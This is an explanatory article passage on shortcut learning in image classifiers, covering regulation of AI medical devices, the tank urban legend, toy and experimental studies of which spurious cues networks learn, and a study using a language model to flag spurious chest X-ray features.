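US law requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from, keep the two separate, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and explain any plan to monitor performance after release. Manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

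Under separate FDA guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing certain future updates and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. This could speed up retraining to correct a known shortcut, if the plan covers that kind of change.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and the data must be representative enough for the intended use. The systems must be suitably accurate and robust, and providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor products and report serious incidents.

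The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Neither the US guidance nor the EU Act prescribes an experiment like the one with surgical ink. A manufacturer could meet a general requirement to test for bias by comparing results across age groups, sexes and skin types, and still not discover that ink affects the classifier. Monitoring overall accuracy might not reveal the problem either if doctors mark only a small share of the lesions they photograph.

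## Could the cue have been named in advance?

Doctors knew that surgeons mark the skin around a lesion with ink, so someone could have listed ink as a possible spurious cue before anyone trained the melanoma network. Whether it is fair to expect this depends on how much people can predict about a network without testing it.

On one view, shortcuts were foreseeable, and developers who didn't look for them were ignoring a known risk. Training adjusts a classifier until it matches the labels, but the labels don't indicate which image property people had in mind. If snow, ink or a hospital's lettering correlates with the label, the classifier will probably use it, whether its features are engineered or learned. There had also been warnings. By 2004, researchers were studying how spammers exploited the cues that linear filters relied on, and in 2011 Torralba and Efros suggested that a boat classifier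 might just be detecting water.

The opposing view is that such a general warning is little help in practice. A photograph has thousands of measurable properties, and many of them correlate with the label in any finite dataset. A developer who knows that a network will use some of them still doesn't know which ones to test. Experts who predicted that networks would recognise objects by overall shape were wrong. Lapuschkin's group didn't foresee that their own border filling would help a network recognise aeroplanes. On this view, the only way to find a particular cue is to train a network and test it.

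### The network that learned the weather

The most famous warning is a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does very well, even on photographs held back from training, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographer took the tank pictures in one kind of weather and the empty scenes in another, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

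*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions dating back to 1992. They disagree on almost every detail:

| Year told | Photographs | What the network had learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sun (tanks) or cloud (no tanks) | More pictures of the same woods |
| 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Cloud (tanks) or sun (no tanks) | The Pentagon ordered new pictures |
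| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Clear or fuzzy photographs | Robot tanks fired wrongly in a trial |
| 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Two rolls of film, one developed darker | The researchers noticed within hours |
| 2012 | An army range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | The network "found" a tank that a dune hid completely |

The 1992 version comes from an article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert, a well-known critic of AI research, told it again in a book that year without the word "legend". One person remembers hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

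No version of the story can be traced to an original report. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, considered a widely used image collection but ruled it out because the 1992 article predates the collection.

In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. A 1962 project report describes a preprocessing step that removed absolute brightness from the images. If the final system used that step, it would have had trouble learning the weather from overall brightness.

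The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a possible origin of the tank story in a 2013 e-mail. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He suggested to the speaker that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, because the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day. He didn't say that anyone had checked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people later retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding. That is plausible, but the connection between the talk and the project is a guess.

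There is no good evidence that the failure ever happened. But if Fredkin remembered correctly, the worry was about 50 years old when AlexNet appeared. Lecturers were certainly using the story to warn students by the 1990s. Fredkin had also named a specific cue just by looking at the pictures, although nobody knows whether he was right.

Knowing the story did not always prevent the mistake. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate until an attribution map indicated that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book". His advice was to "always randomize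 even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail the way the story describes. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of images and train on randomly lightened or darkened copies. These steps protect against a brightness cue because somebody anticipated it, and they would not have helped with the bubbles.

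### A classifier with two cues

A very small example shows why a learning program may rely on the wrong cue even when the right one is available. Suppose each image has only two measurements. The core cue, which people want the classifier to use, has size 1, and the shortcut has size 5. Both match the label y, which is +1 or −1, on every training image:

x = y · (1, 5)

The classifier is logistic regression, which computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them to reduce the loss log(1 + e^(−y · score)). Each image changes the weights by a positive multiple of y · x, which is (1, 5) for every image, so the weights stay in the proportion 1 to 5. If they start at other values, they approach that proportion as they grow.

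The table gives the scores for images whose correct label is +1, using weights of 1 and 5.

| Image | Core cue | Shortcut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 1 | 5 | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| Shortcut missing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut pointing the wrong way | 1 | −5 | 1 − 25 = −24 |

The classifier gets the last image wrong. The core cue still favors the right answer, but the shortcut outweighs it 25 to 1. The shortcut's size counts twice, once in the measurement and once in the learned weight.

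If the designer deletes the second measurement before training, the classifier has only the core cue and gets all three images right. HOG discards colour, so a classifier trained on it can't use colour as a shortcut. But this only works if the designer deletes the measurement that would become the shortcut. SIFT also discards colour, but its features still captured the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on.

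Exceptions in the training data help too, but slowly. Suppose the shortcut points the wrong way in 5% of the training images. The first step of gradient descent then sets the weights on the core cue and the shortcut in the ratio 1 to 4.5. The exceptions score 1 − 22.5 = −21.5, so the classifier gets them all wrong. With enough training, the ratio approaches 1 to 0, because only the core cue fits all the images. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions, as the ResNet-50 could with the 56 waterbirds on land.

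### Simple cues beat complicated ones

Real cues don't come with a size, so researchers have looked for other properties that determine which cue a network uses. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a cue's simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the simplest boundary that separates the classes using only that cue. If positive values of the cue mean one class and negative values the other, the boundary needs one piece. If −1 and 1 both mean one class and 0 means the other, it needs two.

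They then built images with a simple cue and a complicated one by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of convolutional network learned to classify the 50,000 training images perfectly.

To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with a random one. Random photographs had no effect on performance, while random digits reduced it to chance. The networks ignored the photograph when a digit was present, even though a network that received only photographs was right 95.4% of the time.

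Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more reliable ones are available. In another experiment, each example consisted of 50 numbers. One gave a simple cue that allowed 95% accuracy, and each of the other 49 gave a complicated cue that allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. With that cue removed, the same networks reached 100%. Averaging several networks or using adversarial training did not make them use the complicated cues.

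These datasets are extreme by design. A network trained on real photographs often combines cues, as the COVID-19 detectors did when they used some real signs of disease along with the side markers. The experiments still show that a network may not learn a good cue even when it is in the data.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which of four cues a network would learn: colour, size, shape or orientation. The images showed simple objects on a black background. In the training images, each cue predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, the cues pointed to different classes, so a small blue triangle might belong to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. The network's prediction showed which cue it had learned.

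The networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all classified the mixed images by colour with nearly 100% accuracy. For two of the three, accuracy on every other cue was about 33%, which is what guessing gives with three classes. Repeating the training ten times from different random starting weights hardly changed the ranking of the cues.

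To explain the order, they estimated how complex each cue was. They trained ResNets of different sizes on one cue at a time and recorded how many parameters the smallest successful network had.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order. The estimate is not a fully independent explanation of this preference, because both depend on how easily a ResNet learns each cue. But a developer who has labels for several possible cues can still measure how easily a small network learns each one, and expect the model to prefer the easiest.

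But the developer has to think of the cues first. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. The networks classified images like those in training without error, but none of the three cues fully explained how. The researchers suspected that the networks had also used another, unlabeled cue.

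### Reliable cues and available cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two reasons for using a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue matches the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the image. A sensible classifier would care mainly about predictivity, so they measured how far a network departed from the best possible classifier:

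shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

Reliance here means how closely the network's answers follow the shortcut compared with the core cue. The bias runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the network relied on the shortcut exactly as much as it should.

One study used generated datasets of 3,200 examples in which the core cue matched the label 90% of the time. Enlarging the shortcut made it more available. When it was 64 times as large as the core cue, networks relied on it too heavily, even though it matched only 85% of the labels. This bias toward the shortcut was 0.53 in one case that the paper illustrates, and it increased with the number of layers.

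Linear classifiers showed little of this bias, unlike in the two-cue example, because neither cue in these datasets matched every label. The best weights are then finite, so making a cue five times as large makes its best weight a fifth as large and leaves its influence unchanged. When both cues match every label, as in the example, the weights can keep growing and the larger cue keeps its advantage.

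For a simple network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues worked out how the two properties combine. Write a for a cue's availability and μ for a number that increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Suppose a shortcut has a = 5 and μ = 1, so it matches 84% of the labels, while the core cue has a = 1 and μ = 2 and matches 98%. The products aμ are 5 and 2, so the network is more sensitive to the shortcut, even though it is less reliable. The proof applies to very wide networks and uses several approximations, so the formula describes a tendency and can't be used to calculate what a real network will do.

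The group then tested the idea on images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each gave a clue to the label, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network was biased towards the circle even if the circle was less reliable. They also trained networks on Waterbirds images. Accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background rose when the researchers made the bird larger, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour. Networks may therefore rely on backgrounds partly because they fill so much of the picture.

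As a rule of thumb, a developer could check large, uniform areas first. This would have led them to snow, water and plain sky, but not to the copyright tag, which covered a tiny part of the picture.

The smallest possible cue is a single pixel. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using one position and one colour for each class, such as a pure red dot in the same place on every ship. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images classified 94.01% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on the altered images scored 15.56% on the same test images, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained on the original images still recognised 99.52% of the altered ones, so the change had not damaged the pictures.

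The researchers planted this cue on purpose. They chose it without a trained network, using a program that compared 8,192 combinations of position and colour for each class from the images alone. Few people would have noticed it by eye, but a similar program could find such a pixel before training if a developer thought to look for one. Whether developers inspect images by eye or scan them with a program, they have to know roughly what kind of cue to look for.

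### Equal scores, different rules

In the comparison of colour, size, shape and orientation, a rule based on any one of them would have fitted the training images perfectly, so nothing in the task favoured colour. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. The training objective does not fully determine how a model should solve the task, so models with equal scores on an in-distribution test can behave differently under a stress test that deliberately changes the conditions.

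If two networks differ only in their random starting weights and end up using different cues, inspecting the images cannot show which cue a particular network will use. In DeepMind's test of shape against colour, for example, the strength of the preference for shape varied greatly between such networks.

A cue is easier to name in advance when it is much easier to learn than the alternatives. Networks relied on colour in all of Scimeca's repeated runs because it was far easier to learn than the other cues. When two cues are about equally easy to learn, chance has more influence, and the only way to find out which one a network uses is to test that network.

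### Asking a language model to find the cue

If people have trouble thinking of every cue, a program might list them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this with chest drains, a cue researchers already knew about. The group works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

They selected 1,152 training X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The method then worked as follows:

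1. An existing network, trained on X-rays, converted each image into features. The researchers did not retrain it.
2. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed these as 12,288 more specific features, only a few of which are active in any one part of an image.
3. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from the others.
4. For each of these, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received five X-rays with the feature's location highlighted. It described what it saw and scored from 0 to 10 how spurious the feature was.
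5. The researchers used the features with scores of at least 8 to sort a set of X-rays by how strongly they showed the suspected cues. Comparing the two ends of the ranking gave a direction v in the first network's features.
6. They trained a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs, with a penalty for relying on that direction.

The simplest form of the penalty adds a term to the usual loss:

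classification loss + λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)²]

Here z is an image's features, s is the classifier's score, and ∇s(z) · v is how fast the score changes along v. In the two-cue example, v would point along the shortcut. The score would change by 5 for each unit of the shortcut, so the penalty would be 25λ, and training could lower the penalty by shifting weight to the core cue.

When the instructions stated that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, the language model selected 24 features. When the instructions didn't mention drains and called only for cues that were not themselves evidence of the disease, it selected 38, including 18 of the 24. The 38 features responded to drains, heart monitor wires, text at the edge of the image and strips of black padding.

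The test set had 25 patients in each of four groups, defined by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. With standard training, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Training the same classifier on images balanced by diagnosis and drain raised it to 56.0%. When the researchers used existing drain labels to find the direction, the penalty closed most of that gap. When they used directions from the language model's choices, several forms of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

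The language model did not clearly beat the labels, though. Its best results used several directions, while the main comparison used a single direction based on the drain labels. Using several directions also improved the results when the labels supplied the examples. Each test group was so small that one patient changed its accuracy by four percentage points. The accuracy to beat, 56.0%, was also low for a question with two possible answers.

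The method also depended on drain labels in ways that an ordinary developer could not copy. In the fifth step, the researchers sorted X-rays from a set of 600 that they had balanced by diagnosis and presence of a drain. They also used drain labels on validation images to choose settings such as the number of directions. The more general instructions gave the language model a hint by listing medical devices, image borders and text as examples of spurious cues. Chest drains are among the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging, so the model may also have learned about them from published papers.

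A high spuriousness score is also only an opinion about what a feature shows. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how many of the 38 features were false alarms, cues the classifier would never have used. Penalizing a harmless cue may have little effect, but the classifier could get worse if the penalized feature is a real sign of disease.

The same kind of penalty can work very well once someone has correctly identified a cue. Fel and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird was on its usual background. They found the direction for the background from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

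Another approach is to measure how available each suspected cue is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) did this with 500 randomly chosen training images from Waterbirds. The measure worked for a shortcut the network learned early but missed one it learned later. This second shortcut competed with another, because landbirds were so common that their majority also acted as a shortcut. The score also rose when the cue matched the label more often, so it did not separate ease of learning from reliability. Like Scimeca's estimate of complexity, it requires a label for each suspected cue.

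Yang and colleagues avoided this requirement by starting from GPT-4o's wrong answers, but that only works after someone has trained and tested the model.

### Candidates and proof

The evidence favours the first position for kinds of failure. The two-cue example needs only logistic regression, and people were telling stories about such failures decades before AlexNet. Predicting the kind of failure is useful even when nobody can name the cue. Dietterich's students could have photographed the insects in random order, which would have broken the link between bubbles and species without anyone thinking of bubbles. A hospital can likewise collect X-rays of sick and healthy patients from the same machines.

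The second position is closer to the truth for particular cues, but it goes too far if it means that nobody can name a cue before training. Torralba and Efros named the water under boats, and Zech and colleagues warned about chest drains a year before Oakden-Rayner's group measured their effect. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out monitor wires and padding before the researchers trained the classifier, although it needed features from an existing network. An informed observer can see and describe all of these cues. Other networks found aeroplanes by their filled borders, or recognised a hospital department by how its system stored images. Researchers noticed these by-products of data handling only afterwards.

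A correct guess about the cue also has to be tested on the network. The vision transformer that responded to lettering on X-rays may not have used it for diagnosis, and tests with silhouettes had seemed to confirm that networks relied on shape. To find out whether a network relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, for example by erasing the copyright tag, and see how the trained network responds.
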